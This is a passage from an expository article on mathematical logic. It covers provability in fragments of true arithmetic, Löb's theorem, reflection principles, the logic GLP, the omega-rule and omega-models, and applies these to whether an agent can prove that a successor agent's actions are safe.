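T_n proves A exactly when PA proves t → A for some true Pi_n sentence t, where t may be a conjunction of several axioms. The formula expressing this, written □ₙA, is Sigma_{n+1} because it consists of an existential quantifier followed by a Pi_n condition. T_n can therefore express its own consistency and soundness, and the question is whether its uncomputable axioms let it prove them.

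They do not, because T_n satisfies all three derivability conditions. Consider a true Sigma_{n+1} sentence "there is an x such that B(x)", where B is Pi_n. B(k) is true for some number k, so B(k) is an axiom of T_n, and the sentence follows from it. T_n therefore proves every true Sigma_{n+1} sentence, including □ₙA whenever T_n proves A, which gives D1. PA can carry out the same reasoning using the formula True_n, so it proves σ → □ₙσ for every Sigma_{n+1} sentence σ, which gives D3. D2 holds as it does for any definable theory. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018) note in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* that even elementary arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, proves all of this.

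Chao and Seraji conclude that T_n obeys Löb's theorem, even in the form of a single provable statement, and so cannot prove its own consistency. It follows that T_n proves an instance of local reflection for itself, "if T_n proves A, then A", only when it already proves A.

T_n is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes some true Pi_n sentence, or equivalently, when PA proves a false Sigma_n sentence. Con(T_n) is therefore equivalent to the Sigma_n-soundness of PA. For n = 1, this means that PA never proves that a program halts when it actually runs forever. T_1 proves the right answer to "does p halt?" for every program p, but it does not prove this general statement about PA.

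### The generalised second theorem

Chao and Seraji extend the result to theories that contain only some of the true Pi_n sentences, or none beyond what PA proves.

**Theorem.** Let T be a theory that includes PA, has a Sigma_{n+1} definition and is Sigma_n-sound. Then T does not prove that it is Sigma_n-sound.

For n = 0 this is Gödel's second theorem, because a Sigma_1 definition amounts to a computable list of axioms and Sigma_0-soundness amounts to consistency.

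The proof strengthens T to a theory that satisfies the derivability conditions. Let T\* be T together with all true Pi_n sentences. If T proves a false Sigma_n sentence σ, then ¬σ is a true Pi_n sentence, so T\* is inconsistent. Conversely, if T\* is inconsistent, then T refutes some true Pi_n sentence and so proves a false Sigma_n one. "T is Sigma_n-sound" is therefore equivalent to "T\* is consistent". Provability in T\* is Sigma_{n+1}, and T\* proves every true Sigma_{n+1} sentence, so Löb's argument applies to T\* just as it does to T_n. Hence T\* does not prove its own consistency. Since T is part of T\*, T does not prove that T\* is consistent either, and so does not prove its own Sigma_n-soundness.

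This version of the proof assumes that PA can prove that T includes PA. That assumption may fail if someone defines the axioms of T in a roundabout way. Chao and Seraji remove it with a longer argument about a sentence γ equivalent to "T together with ¬γ is Sigma_n-sound". *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for ∑n-Definable Theories of Arithmetic* (2017) proves the same theorem.

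The theorem needs its condition on the definition. For example, define the axioms of V by the formula "x is an axiom of PA, and PA is Sigma_n-sound". PA is in fact sound, so V has exactly the axioms of PA. PA also proves that V is Sigma_n-sound, by cases. If PA is Sigma_n-sound, then so is V, because it has the same axioms. If PA is not, V has no axioms and proves only truths of logic. So V proves its own Sigma_n-soundness, as expressed using this definition. The theorem does not apply because the definition is Pi_{n+1} rather than Sigma_{n+1}. The proof should not reassure anyone, since it would work just as well if PA were unsound.

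This kind of definition allows stronger results in second-order arithmetic, where variables can also range over sets of numbers. For some classes Γ of second-order formulas, the claim that a theory is Γ-sound itself belongs to Γ. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (2024) shows that, for these classes, every sound theory with an arithmetical definition has a sound, Γ-definable extension that proves its own Γ-soundness. The exact match between the complexity of a theory's definition and the soundness it cannot prove is therefore specific to first-order arithmetic. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) studies this relationship further. Even in first-order arithmetic, the theorem does not rule out proofs of weaker soundness claims. Chao and Seraji construct a Sigma_{n+1}-definable theory that proves its own Sigma_{n−1}-soundness.

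### What each fragment proves about the one below

T_{n+1} proves local reflection for T_n, meaning that for every sentence A it proves "if T_n proves A, then A". The proof has two cases.

- T_n proves A. Then T_{n+1} proves A as well, and the implication follows.
- T_n does not prove A. Then ¬□ₙA is a true Pi_{n+1} sentence, and so it is an axiom of T_{n+1}. The implication follows because its "if" part is false.

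Beklemishev (2024), in *On the unification problem for GLP*, traces the argument to Feferman, who used it for T_1 and PA. Kolmakov and Beklemishev give it for every n. The argument doesn't use the soundness of T_n, because in the first case T_{n+1} proves A itself, and in the second it has an axiom stating that T_n does not prove A.

T_{n+1} proves only part of uniform reflection for T_n. Con(T_n) is a true Pi_{n+1} sentence, so T_{n+1} contains it. Let A(x) be a Pi_{n+1} formula, and suppose that T_n proves A(x) for some x although A(x) is false. Then ¬A(x) is a true Sigma_{n+1} sentence, and T_n proves it too, which contradicts Con(T_n). T_{n+1} can formalize this argument, so it proves "for every x, if T_n proves A(x), then A(x)" for all Pi_{n+1} formulas A.

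T_{n+1} does not prove the same statement for Sigma_{n+1} formulas. Let A(x) be "x codes a true Sigma_{n+1} sentence". Uniform reflection for A(x) implies that PA is Sigma_{n+1}-sound, which is equivalent to Con(T_{n+1}), and T_{n+1} does not prove its own consistency. For example, when n = 0, T_1 proves "if PA proves that p halts, then p halts" for each particular program p, but it does not prove "for every p, if PA proves that p halts, then p halts".

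| Claim about T_n | T_n | T_{n+1} | T_{n+2} | TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_n is consistent | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Local reflection, for every sentence | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform reflection, for all Pi_{n+1} formulas | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform reflection, for all Sigma_{n+1} formulas | no | no | yes | yes |
| Uniform reflection, for all formulas | no | no | no | yes |

The last row holds for every m. Full uniform reflection, even for PA alone, implies Con(T_m) for each m, so no T_m proves all of it. The r.e. theory S_1, which is PA plus uniform reflection for PA, does prove it. A theory with computable axioms can therefore prove general statements about soundness that some theories with uncomputable sets of true axioms cannot.

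### Why an agent needs the uniform form

Suppose an agent uses T_{n+1} and considers a successor that uses T_n. Neither agent could run on a computer without an oracle for the true sentences among its axioms, so assume each has one. For any single action b, the agent can prove "if T_n proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". If the successor can only press one of ten buttons, ten such proofs are enough for the agent to approve it.

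No finite set of such proofs covers a successor that can find new actions. The instances are also of little use for delegation. To prove one as described above, the agent must either prove Safe(b) itself or learn from its oracle that the successor will never prove it. Either way, it has settled the question it wanted the successor to work on. Uniform reflection avoids this because one proof covers every action in advance.

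How much uniform reflection is available depends on the goal. If Safe(b) is Pi_c, with c ≥ 1, the results above imply that an agent using T_m can give the general proof for a successor using T_n exactly when m ≥ n + 1 and m ≥ c. "No disaster ever happens" is typically a Pi_1 goal, so an agent using T_1 can approve a successor that uses PA for it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is Pi_2, since it says that for every request there is a time when it is answered. An agent using T_1 cannot approve even a PA successor for this goal, although T_1 contains every instance of local reflection for PA.

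The chain of approvals is again finite. With a Pi_2 goal, an agent using T_5 can approve one using T_4, which can approve one using T_3, and so on down to an agent using T_1, which can approve nothing. An agent using TA could approve one using T_n for any n, but, as with S_ω, only finitely many approvals could follow.

An ordinary computer can use the fragments indirectly by searching for proofs in PA that some T_n proves A. Any A found this way is true because PA is sound. Kolmakov and Beklemishev show that the sentences PA proves to be theorems of T_1 are the theorems of PA with local reflection added ε₀ times, where ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. If the search covers every T_n at once, it yields exactly S_1, a result they credit to Mingzhong Cai.

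Half of Cai's result has a short proof. PA proves that T_{n+1} proves Con(T_n), by considering two cases. If T_n is inconsistent, so is T_{n+1}, which then proves everything. If T_n is consistent, Con(T_n) is a true Pi_{n+1} sentence and hence an axiom of T_{n+1}. The sentences Con(T_n), for all n, together amount to uniform reflection for PA. So a computer that relies on every T_n ends up at S_1, one step above PA in the series S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, and it could have adopted S_1 directly.

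### The logic of the ladder

A system called GLP captures the general laws that relate these theories. It is a propositional logic, so its letters stand for whole sentences, and it has a box [n] for each number n, which we can read as "T_n proves". We write ⟨n⟩A for ¬[n]¬A, "A is consistent with T_n". Beklemishev gives its principles. Each box satisfies D1, D2 and Löb's theorem on its own, and two more axioms connect the boxes:

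- [m]A → [n]A, for m ≤ n. Whatever T_m proves, the larger theories prove.
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A, for m < n. If A is consistent with T_m, then T_n proves that it is.

The second axiom holds because "A is consistent with T_m" is a Pi_{m+1} sentence. In GLP, the proof of local reflection by cases becomes a short derivation of [1]([0]A → A).

Beklemishev also shows that local reflection is all that T_1 adds at this level of generality. GLP proves [1]A exactly when A follows in GLP from instances of [0]B → B. One instance is enough to prove the consistency of PA, and a second gives the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Beklemishev proves that k instances never give k + 1 levels of consistency. An agent that relies on local reflection therefore needs more instances for each further level it wants to establish.

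GLP is also complete for this reading, meaning it proves every propositional law that holds of the theories T_n whatever sentences the letters stand for. *Provability Models* (2025) credits this result to Giorgi Japaridze's work of 1985, while Kolmakov and Beklemishev credit Konstantin Ignatiev, who followed Japaridze. Although no program can list the theorems of T_n for n ≥ 1, a program can decide which of these laws hold, because GLP is decidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deciding them is no harder than deciding the corresponding laws for provability in PA alone.

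The same laws hold under a second reading of the boxes. Fernández-Duque and Joosten (2017), in *The omega-rule interpretation of transfinite provability logic*, explain that Japaridze had already considered reading the higher boxes as provability using the omega-rule. The number on a box then limits how deeply a proof may nest applications of the rule.

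## Does a rule with infinitely many premises let a theory prove itself sound?

Adding true sentences to PA as axioms gives the theories T_n, and none of them proves its own consistency. The omega-rule changes the logic instead of the axioms. It lets us infer "for all x, A(x)" from the premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. If all the premises are true, so is the conclusion, because the premises cover every natural number. Ordinary logic does not include the rule, because its proofs are finite and can use only finitely many premises.

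Alfred Tarski lectured on the rule in Warsaw in 1927. It has had several names, and Rosser (1937), in *Gödel Theorems for Non-Constructive Logics*, called it Carnap's rule because Rudolf Carnap had used it to define which sentences are analytic.

### Infinite proofs without infinite branches

A proof that uses the rule is infinite, but we can picture it as a tree with its conclusion at the root. In one version that Fernández-Duque and Joosten describe, every node has a sentence. A sentence at the tip of a branch must be an ordinary theorem of the starting theory. Any other sentence A follows from the sentences directly above it, which are B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on for some formula B(x), together with "if B(x) holds for all x, then A".

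The tree must also have no infinite branch. Without this condition we could prove 0 = 1. Let B(x) be the sentence 0 = 1, which does not depend on x. Then 0 = 1 rests on infinitely many copies of 0 = 1 and a truth of logic, each copy rests on further copies, and so on forever. Every step follows the rule, but no branch of copies reaches a theorem. The procrastination paradox has the same structure, because each version of the agent relies on a later version to press the button.

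A tree can have no finite height even if every branch ends. For example, the first branch from the root might have one step, the second two, and so on, so that no number bounds their lengths. Ordinals measure the depth of such trees. A tip has depth 0, and the depth of any other node is the least ordinal greater than the depths of all the nodes directly above it.

By induction on the depth of these trees, if every tip is true and every step preserves truth, then the root is true. So a sound theory stays sound when we add the omega-rule. However, a machine cannot check these proofs in general, because the concept of a derivation with the rule is undecidable, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Carnap rule*.

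### The rule gives exactly true arithmetic

Robinson's arithmetic has no induction axioms, but it can prove the result of any particular calculation. With the omega-rule it proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

**Theorem.** For every sentence A of arithmetic, Robinson's arithmetic with the omega-rule proves A if A is true, and proves ¬A if A is false.

The proof is by induction on the number of logical symbols in A. We can assume that A uses only "not", "and" and "for all", since these define the others.

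- If A has no logical symbols, it is an equation between two particular numbers, and a calculation proves or refutes it.
- If A is ¬B, then the induction hypothesis gives a proof of B or of ¬B, and either one settles A.
- If A is "B and C", then proofs of both parts give a proof of A, and a refutation of either part gives a refutation of A.
- If A is "for all x, B(x)" and A is true, then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true. Each has fewer logical symbols than A, so each has a proof, and one application of the omega-rule proves A.
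- If A is "for all x, B(x)" and A is false, then B(n) is false for some n. The induction hypothesis gives a proof of ¬B(n), and ordinary logic then gives ¬A.

PA's induction axioms therefore become redundant, and we can also derive them directly. For each number n, we can prove in ordinary logic that "if B(0), and B(x) implies B(x + 1) for every x, then B(n)" by starting from B(0) and applying the implication n times. Applying the omega-rule once to these infinitely many results gives the induction axiom for B.

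TA is also the only consistent theory in the language of arithmetic that includes Robinson's arithmetic and is closed under the omega-rule. By the theorem, any such theory contains all of TA. If it also contained a false sentence A, it would be inconsistent, because ¬A is true and therefore already in the theory.

With the omega-rule, any false theorem therefore leads to a contradiction. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory under ordinary logic. For each number, this theory proves that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA. The omega-rule lets it conclude from these theorems that PA is consistent, which contradicts the added axiom.

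### One application proves consistency

The same argument gives a short proof of Con(PA). For each number n, PA can prove by a finite computation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. A single application of the omega-rule to these infinitely many theorems gives Con(PA).

This proof gives a doubter no new reason to believe that PA is consistent. To apply the rule, a reasoner must have all the premises, which means having already checked every possible proof in PA and found no contradiction. The rule turns that result into one sentence that a theory can use in further proofs.

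One application of the omega-rule also proves uniform reflection for PA. For any formula A(x) and any numbers p and n, PA proves the sentence "if p codes a proof of A(n) in PA, then A(n)". If p codes such a proof, PA proves A(n), and so proves the sentence. If p does not, PA proves that it does not, and the sentence follows. We can code each pair p, n as a single number, so one application covers all the pairs and gives "for every n, if PA proves A(n), then A(n)".

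No T_n proves all of uniform reflection for PA, because the axioms T_n adds are true sentences of limited complexity. One application of the omega-rule, by contrast, works for formulas of any complexity.

### Counting the nested uses

If we limit the number of uses of the rule, the theorems no longer make up TA, and a formula of arithmetic can define them. Rosser considered such limits in 1937, starting with Peano's axioms and the logical system of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. He allowed one use of the rule, then two, and so on through the finite numbers to ω, ω + 1 and beyond.

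Only uses on the same branch matter for this count. Fernández-Duque and Joosten recall George Boolos's observation that parallel uses add no strength. If we can prove "for all x, B(x)" and "for all x, C(x)" with one use each, we can instead prove "B(n) and C(n)" for each n and apply the rule once.

Let R_k be the set of sentences of arithmetic that PA proves with at most k nested uses of the rule. R_0 is PA, and R_1 is the theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that results from adding to PA each general statement all of whose instances PA proves.

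Each nested use of the rule handles two blocks of quantifiers. For example, "program p halts on every input" is a Pi_2 sentence. If it is true, PA proves "p halts on input n" for each n by running the program, and one application of the rule gives the general statement. One use is also enough for any true Sigma_3 sentence, because it follows from a true Pi_2 sentence with a particular number in place of the existential variable. Repeating this argument shows that R_k proves every true Sigma_{2k+1} sentence.

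The complexity of provability grows at the same rate. R_{k+1} proves A if *there is* a formula B such that R_k proves B(n) *for every* n and PA proves "if B(x) holds for all x, then A". Each use of the rule therefore adds two quantifier blocks to the definition, so provability in R_k is Sigma_{2k+1}.

R_k thus proves every true sentence with the same complexity as its own provability predicate. This gives D1, as it does for T_n. PA can formalize the argument, which gives D3. D2 holds because we can combine two proofs. By Löb's theorem, R_k does not prove its own consistency.

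R_{k+1} proves uniform reflection for R_k for every formula of arithmetic. For k = 0 this is the argument for PA above. For larger k we need a finite code for an infinite proof. Fernández-Duque and Joosten's codes contain the formula B used in the last application of the rule and an ordinary proof of "if B(x) holds for all x, then A". A number c codes a correct proof of A in R_k if R_{k−1} proves every instance of its formula B. This is a Pi_{2k} claim. If c codes a proof of A(n), then R_k proves A(n). If it does not, then "c does not code a proof of A(n)" is a true Sigma_{2k} sentence, so R_k proves that sentence. In both cases R_k proves "if c codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)". One more application of the rule proves this for all c and n.

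An agent that uses R_{k+1} can therefore approve a successor that uses R_k for any goal expressible by a formula of arithmetic. With the T_n, an agent may need to be several steps ahead of its successor if the goal is complex. But a chain of approvals through the R_k is still finite. An agent that uses R_5 can start a chain of five approvals, ending with an agent that uses PA.

### Stating the soundness of the full rule

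If the omega-rule can be nested without limit, the theorems in the language of arithmetic are exactly TA. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of that language then expresses "provable with the omega-rule", so the language has no sentence stating that the full rule is sound.

Second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers, can express it with a formula. The usual starting theory is ACA_0, which contains basic arithmetic, an induction axiom for sets, and axioms saying that every arithmetical formula defines a set. A Pi^1_1 sentence has the form "for every set X, ...", with no other quantifiers over sets. A Sigma^1_1 sentence begins with "there is a set X" instead.

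Let T be ACA_0, and let ■A be the sentence "A belongs to every set of sentences that contains the axioms of T and is closed under logic and the omega-rule". This Pi^1_1 sentence is true exactly when A has a proof in T with the omega-rule. Let T^ω be the set of all sentences with such a proof.

T^ω includes every true Pi^1_1 sentence of its language, which Fernández-Duque and Joosten give as a reason for studying proofs with the rule. The proof expresses the truth of a sentence through the shape of a proof tree. Every Pi^1_1 sentence is equivalent to one that says "for every infinite sequence f of numbers, some finite beginning of f passes the test R", where a computer can carry out R. We arrange the finite sequences in a tree, placing directly above each sequence s the sequences that extend it by one number, and we stop a branch as soon as a sequence passes. If the sentence is true, every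 branch ends.

Working down from the tips, we show that for each sequence s in the tree, T^ω proves "every infinite sequence that begins with s passes R at some point".

- At a tip, s or one of its beginnings already passes, and a computation proves this.
- At any other s, we already have the statement for s followed by 0, for s followed by 1, and so on. One application of the omega-rule combines them. Any infinite sequence that begins with s has some number next, so the statement holds for s.

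At the bottom of the tree, s is empty and the statement is the original sentence.

D1 follows because if T^ω proves A, then ■A is a true Pi^1_1 sentence, so T^ω proves ■A. D2 holds because any set closed under logic is closed under modus ponens. Formalizing the argument for D1 gives D3. By Löb's theorem, T^ω therefore proves "if ■A, then A" only when it proves A. In particular, T^ω does not prove ¬■(0 = 1), which expresses the consistency of T with the omega-rule.

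Since ¬■(0 = 1) is true, the omega-rule does not prove every truth of second-order arithmetic. The induction that worked for first-order sentences fails at "for all sets X", because the rule has a premise for each number but not for each set. The richer language can express the rule's soundness, but the rule is incomplete for that language.

An ordinary agent that uses T without the omega-rule is no better able to prove that the infinite proofs are sound. Suppose T proves "if ■A, then A". T also proves that every ordinary theorem of T has a proof with the rule, so it proves "if T proves A, then A". By the ordinary form of Löb's theorem, T proves A.

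Theories with a Pi^1_1 definition need not be closed under the rule, and D1 may fail for those that are not. A theorem of Suzuki and Yokoyama covers these theories too. If a theory T includes ACA_0, has a Pi^1_1 definition and proves no false Sigma^1_1 sentence, then T does not prove that it is Sigma^1_1-sound. Their proof, which they credit to a referee, applies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only to a finite set of axioms.

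1. Suppose that T proves its own Sigma^1_1-soundness. The proof uses finitely many axioms A_1, ..., A_m, and we can include among them enough of ACA_0 for Gödel's theorem.
2. Let F consist of these axioms together with the true Pi^1_1 sentences "A_1 is an axiom of T", ..., "A_m is an axiom of T".
3. F is consistent. Otherwise T would prove that some A_i is not an axiom of T, which is a false Sigma^1_1 sentence.
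4. F can carry out step 3 itself, since it proves that T is Sigma^1_1-sound and that each A_i is an axiom of T. So F proves its own consistency.
5. This contradicts Gödel's second theorem, because F is a finite, consistent theory.

Any proof that an uncomputable theory gives of its own soundness would thus contain a finite theory that proves its own consistency.

### The same logic, except for quantifiers

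Boolos compared the general laws of provability with and without the omega-rule. For ordinary provability in PA, these laws form the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms include D2 and Löb's theorem, written □(□A → A) → □A, and it has a rule that derives □A from A. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields exactly the propositional laws that PA proves about its own provability. As Fernández-Duque and Joosten report, Boolos found that GL is also the right system when the box means provability in second-order arithmetic with unlimited use of the omega-rule. He also showed that ordinary provability and provability with the omega-rule together obey exactly the laws of GLP with two boxes.

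Propositional laws therefore cannot distinguish a box that stands for finite proofs from one that stands for infinite proofs, but the Barcan formula, which has a quantifier, can. Under this formula, if A(x) is provable for every x, then "for all x, A(x)" is provable. It fails for PA when A(x) is "x does not code a proof of a contradiction", which is Weaver's example. For ■, the formula is the omega-rule, and T^ω proves it. The formula is also the quantifier principle in McGee's theorem, so Stern's derivation from Löb's theorem gives a second proof that T^ω does not prove its own consistency. Unlike an agent that uses PA, an agent that uses T^ω can pass from "each of my successor's actions is provably safe" to "it is provable that all of them are safe", but it still cannot pass from "provably safe" to "safe".

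Fernández-Duque and Joosten work out the case between these extremes, in which the nesting may go beyond every finite number but has a limit. They fix a well-order that a computer can describe, such as the ordinals up to some point, and write [λ]A for "T proves A using omega-rules nested to depth at most λ". They want this notion to satisfy the following recursion:

[λ]A holds if and only if either T proves A, or for some formula B(x) and some ξ < λ, [ξ]B(n) holds for every n and T proves "if B(x) holds for all x, then A".

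They define [λ]A in second-order arithmetic to mean that every set of pairs satisfying the recursion contains (λ, A). Like ■A, this is a Pi^1_1 sentence.

Under this definition, [λ]A would hold trivially for every A if no set satisfied the recursion, and T may be too weak to prove that such a set exists. Fernández-Duque and Joosten add its existence as an axiom and show that this cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent. If T is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem T together with "T is inconsistent" is also consistent. This extended theory proves that T proves everything, so it also proves that the set of all pairs satisfies the recursion. Hence T is consistent with the existence of a suitable set.

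They prove D3 for these notions by induction on λ. Suppose A has a proof of depth λ that derives it from B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, each with a proof of some lower depth ξ. By the induction hypothesis, for each n there is a proof of depth ξ that [ξ]B(n). Applying the rule once more gives a proof of depth λ that [ξ]B(n) holds for every n. The rest is a finite check of an ordinary proof, so there is a proof of depth λ that [λ]A.

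So each bounded notion obeys Löb's theorem too. Fernández-Duque and Joosten show that together these notions obey exactly the laws of GLP, with a box for each ordinal in the well-order. If ξ < λ and A is consistent with proofs of depth ξ, then this fact has a proof of depth λ. Agents with these theories could therefore certify the consistency of successors that use smaller depths. Even if they began at an infinite depth, the certificates would end after finitely many successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

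### Models with the right numbers

The limit on the omega-rule can also be stated in terms of models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's theorems are true, and Gödel's completeness theorem says that a theory is consistent exactly when it has a model. The model may contain extra "numbers" after 0, 1, 2 and so on. An omega-model is a model of second-order arithmetic that has no extra numbers, though it may leave out some sets of numbers. The omega-rule preserves truth in every omega-model. Leon Henkin and Steven Orey proved in the 1950s that a theory stays consistent under the rule exactly when it has an omega-model.

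We can code a countable collection of sets of numbers as one set X, where the i-th set contains j exactly when X contains 2^i × 3^j. An omega-model can therefore contain a set that codes another omega-model, and we can state in a sentence of second-order arithmetic that T has a coded omega-model.

**Omega-model incompleteness.** Let T be a theory that includes ACA_0 and has a computable list of axioms. If T has an omega-model, then it has an omega-model that contains no coded omega-model of T.

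It follows that T cannot prove that it has a coded omega-model, even with the omega-rule, since the rule lets T prove only what is true in every omega-model of T. Mummert and Simpson (2004), in *An Incompleteness Theorem for βn-Models*, credit the theorem to Harvey Friedman's 1967 thesis. John Steel later proved it using facts about computability instead of Gödel's theorem. Suzuki and Yokoyama note that his version covers every theory with a Pi^1_1 definition.

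Mummert and Simpson extend the theorem to models that are right about more than numbers. A β_n-model is an omega-model that gives the correct truth value to every Sigma^1_n claim about its sets, that is, every claim with n alternating blocks of set quantifiers beginning with "there is". Their proof considers a theory U with a modest extension of ACA_0 and two further axioms:

- (P) There is a coded β_n-model of T.
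- (Q) Every coded β_n-model of T contains a coded β_n-model of T.

Reasoning in U, take a model X as in P. X satisfies the extension of ACA_0, as all β_n-models do. By Q, X contains a coded β_n-model of T, so X satisfies P. Now let Y be any set in X that satisfies the definition of a coded β_n-model of T inside X. Since X is a β_n-model, Y really is a coded β_n-model of T, so by Q, Y contains another. Hence X also satisfies Q, so X is a model of U. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. Therefore P implies the negation of Q, which means that if T has a β_n-model, some β_n-model of T contains no coded β_n-model of T.

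They also derive a version of Löb's theorem. For a sentence A, suppose that every β_n-model of T satisfies "if A is true in all coded β_n-models of T, then A". Then every β_n-model of T satisfies A. The same obstacle therefore remains when provability is replaced by truth in a class of well-behaved models.

*Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies (2019)* gives a different proof, by descent. If every β-model (that is, β_1-model) of T contained a coded β-model of T, then some model would contain N_0, N_0 would contain N_1, and so on without end. The paper shows that such an infinite descent is impossible. For the same reason, a chain of theories that each certify the next must end if the certificates have to get weaker along a well-order.

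A theory can use omega-models to certify a weaker theory. Let σ be a sentence of the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that θ(X, Y)", where θ has no set quantifiers. The omega-model reflection of σ is the statement that every set belongs to some coded omega-model of σ. *On the Π^1_2 consequences of Π^1_1-CA_0* (2024) notes that, given ACA_0, this principle implies both σ and the consistency of σ. To derive σ, let A be any set and let M be an omega-model of σ that contains A. Then M contains a set Y for which θ(A, Y) is true in M. Since θ quantifies only over numbers, and M has the standard numbers, θ(A, Y) is true. Consistency follows because σ has a model. If σ is consistent and implies the axioms of ACA_0, then by Gödel's second theorem σ does not prove its own consistency, so it does not prove this principle either.

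### Infinitely long sentences

Infinitely long sentences can replace infinite proofs. The logic L_{ω1,ω} allows us to join countably many sentences with "and" or "or", while the quantifiers still come in finite blocks. We can then write the sentence

for every x, x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or ...

Every model of basic arithmetic plus this sentence is a copy of the natural numbers. The sentence also makes the omega-rule unnecessary. From A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, we can infer their infinite conjunction. Since every x is one of the numbers listed, "for all x, A(x)" follows.

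One such sentence, the infinite conjunction of "if T proves A, then A" over all arithmetical sentences A, states that a theory T is sound for all of arithmetic. We can also define arithmetical truth. If A_0, A_1, A_2, ... are all the sentences of arithmetic, then "x codes a true sentence" can be written as "x is the code of A_0, and A_0; or x is the code of A_1, and A_1; or ...". Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the definition is not a formula of arithmetic.

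The infinite language cannot do the same for all its own sentences. It has a different infinite sentence for each set of natural numbers, so it has uncountably many sentences, and the natural numbers cannot code them all. Logicians therefore work with countable fragments. Each takes its sentences from an admissible set, a collection of sets closed under basic ways of building sets and a form of definition by recursion.

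Jon Barwise proved a completeness theorem for these fragments, which states that any sentence in the fragment that is true in every model has a proof in the same admissible set. A sentence is therefore provable in the fragment when the admissible set contains a proof of it, and that proof can be checked without going outside the set. This makes provability the counterpart of a Sigma_1 sentence, even though the proofs are infinite. For the smallest admissible set that contains the set of natural numbers, the sets of numbers definable in this way are exactly the Pi^1_1 sets, so provability has the same complexity as provability with the omega-rule.

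Barwise's theorem therefore restores what made D1 hold for r.e. theories. Suppose a theory in the fragment has axioms that list the members of every set in the collection. If the collection contains a proof of A, the theory can identify and check it, so it proves that A is provable. If the theory is also strong enough to formalize this argument, D3 holds, and Löb's theorem follows by the usual ten-line proof.

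Montague's theorem, which does not need D3, also carries over to infinite sentences. So a consistent theory of this kind with D1 cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" for every sentence A of its own fragment. We also cannot combine these implications into one sentence of the fragment, because their conjunction would have a part for every sentence of the fragment, including itself, and no sentence can be a part of itself. The conjunction belongs to a larger fragment, and stating soundness for that fragment takes an even longer sentence.

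## How much of the infinite rule can a machine use?

The omega-rule draws a conclusion from infinitely many proofs, and a computer can store only finitely many symbols. But a finite program that outputs a proof of A(n) for any given n can represent all of these proofs.

### Proofs written as programs

The recursive omega-rule lets us infer "for all x, A(x)" if some program, given any number n, outputs a proof of A(n). These proofs may also use the rule, so a proof can be a program whose outputs contain further programs. Frittaion (2021), in *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule*, gives each proof a code number. The code for an ordinary logical step is built from the codes of its premises, while the code for a use of the omega-rule contains a program that outputs the codes of its premises.

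For example, a program can take a number n and compute whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. If n does not, the program writes out the computation as a PA proof of that fact. If ZF is consistent, the program succeeds for every n, so it is a proof of Con(ZF) that uses the omega-rule once.

The recursive rule proves every sentence in TA, just as the full rule does, even though there are uncountably many ways to choose one proof for each A(n) and only countably many programs. Joseph Shoenfield usually gets the credit for this result, which he published in 1959, but according to *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Kurt Schütte had already proved it in 1956.

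Schütte's proof builds a tree by searching for a proof of A. Each node has a finite list of sentences, and we count a list as true if at least one of its sentences is true. We first rewrite A so that "not" applies only to equations. The list at the root contains only A. A branch ends when its list contains a true equation or a true negated equation. Otherwise we take the first sentence that we can break down and put new lists directly above the old one:

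- For "B or C", one list with both B and C in its place.
- For "B and C", two lists, one with B in its place and one with C.
- For "for all x, B(x)", infinitely many lists, with B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on in its place.
- For "there is an x such that B(x)", one list with B(m) in its place, where m is the least number not yet tried. The original sentence moves to the end of the list, so that we can try further numbers later.

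If only false equations and false negated equations remain, the branch repeats the same list forever.

A program can compute any part of this tree from A. If every branch ends, the tree is a proof of A, and A is true because each step leads from true lists down to a true list. If some branch never ends, A is false, because every sentence on that branch is false by induction on length. For example, if "there is an x such that B(x)" is on the branch, then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on eventually appear there too. These sentences are shorter, so by induction they are all false, which makes the original sentence false. The tree is therefore a proof of A exactly when A is true.

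Using a program makes the tree deeper. For the sentence "for every x there is a y such that y = x + 1", the full rule lets us pick the right y for each x. The program's search instead tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches x + 1, so the branches get longer as x grows, and no finite number bounds their length. Frittaion puts the depth of the tree below ω·(k + 1) for a true sentence that takes k steps to build up from equations, so every true sentence has a tree of depth less than ω².

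Shoenfield's own proof used a theorem of Georg Kreisel, Hao Wang and himself, which ties the truth of each sentence to whether a certain order is a well-order. Franzen (2003) questioned the published proof of that theorem in *The recursive omega rule*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He argued that the order it constructs may not be a well-order even when the sentence is true. He also asked whether anyone had published a full proof of Shoenfield's bound of ω^ω on the number of uses of the rule. Schütte's argument does not need the theorem, so completeness holds whether or not the theorem's published proof has a gap.

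### No program can check them

No program can tell valid infinite proofs from invalid ones. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence A is true by computing its search tree and checking whether the tree is a valid proof, and no program can decide this for every sentence. No formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of valid proofs either, because such a formula would let us define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Frittaion proves the stronger result that this set is Pi^1_1-complete. This means that the set has a Pi^1_1 definition and that a program can translate any question of the form "does the number n satisfy this Pi^1_1 formula?" into a question about whether some code is valid.

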